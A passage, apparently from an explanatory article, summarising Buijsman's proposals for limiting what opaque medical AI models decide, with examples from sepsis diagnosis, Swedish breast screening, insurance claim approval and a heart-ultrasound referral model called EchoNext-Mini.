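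Buijsman therefore recommends changing what models do. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque model still leads to better results despite these difficulties, there is no objection to it based on results, but advises against systems whose output is much the same as the final decision. One alternative is a system for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and tests to tell them apart. Doctors can then use the test results to explain their diagnosis. In a Swedish study of breast screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined the scans separately, in place of the usual two radiologists. Patients had further tests if either found possible cancer. This saved work and detected more cancers.

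A health insurer found another solution, in which a model approves claims that score highly enough and sends the rest to employees, who judge them without AI help. This works because the model can only approve claims, which does the customer no harm. In heart disease, the safer answer is usually to order a scan, so a hospital could let EchoNext-Mini send patients for an ultrasound without a doctor's approval, but not let it declare them healthy.

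Even that rule would miss the man on the new drug, because his trace looks normal to both the model and the cardiologist. To protect him, the hospital could scan anyone who takes a heart drug that no patient in the model's training data took, whatever the model or the cardiologist concludes. Nobody would have to explain the model's output, but the developer would have to record which medicines the patients in the training data took, and the hospital would have to ask each new patient which medicines they take.
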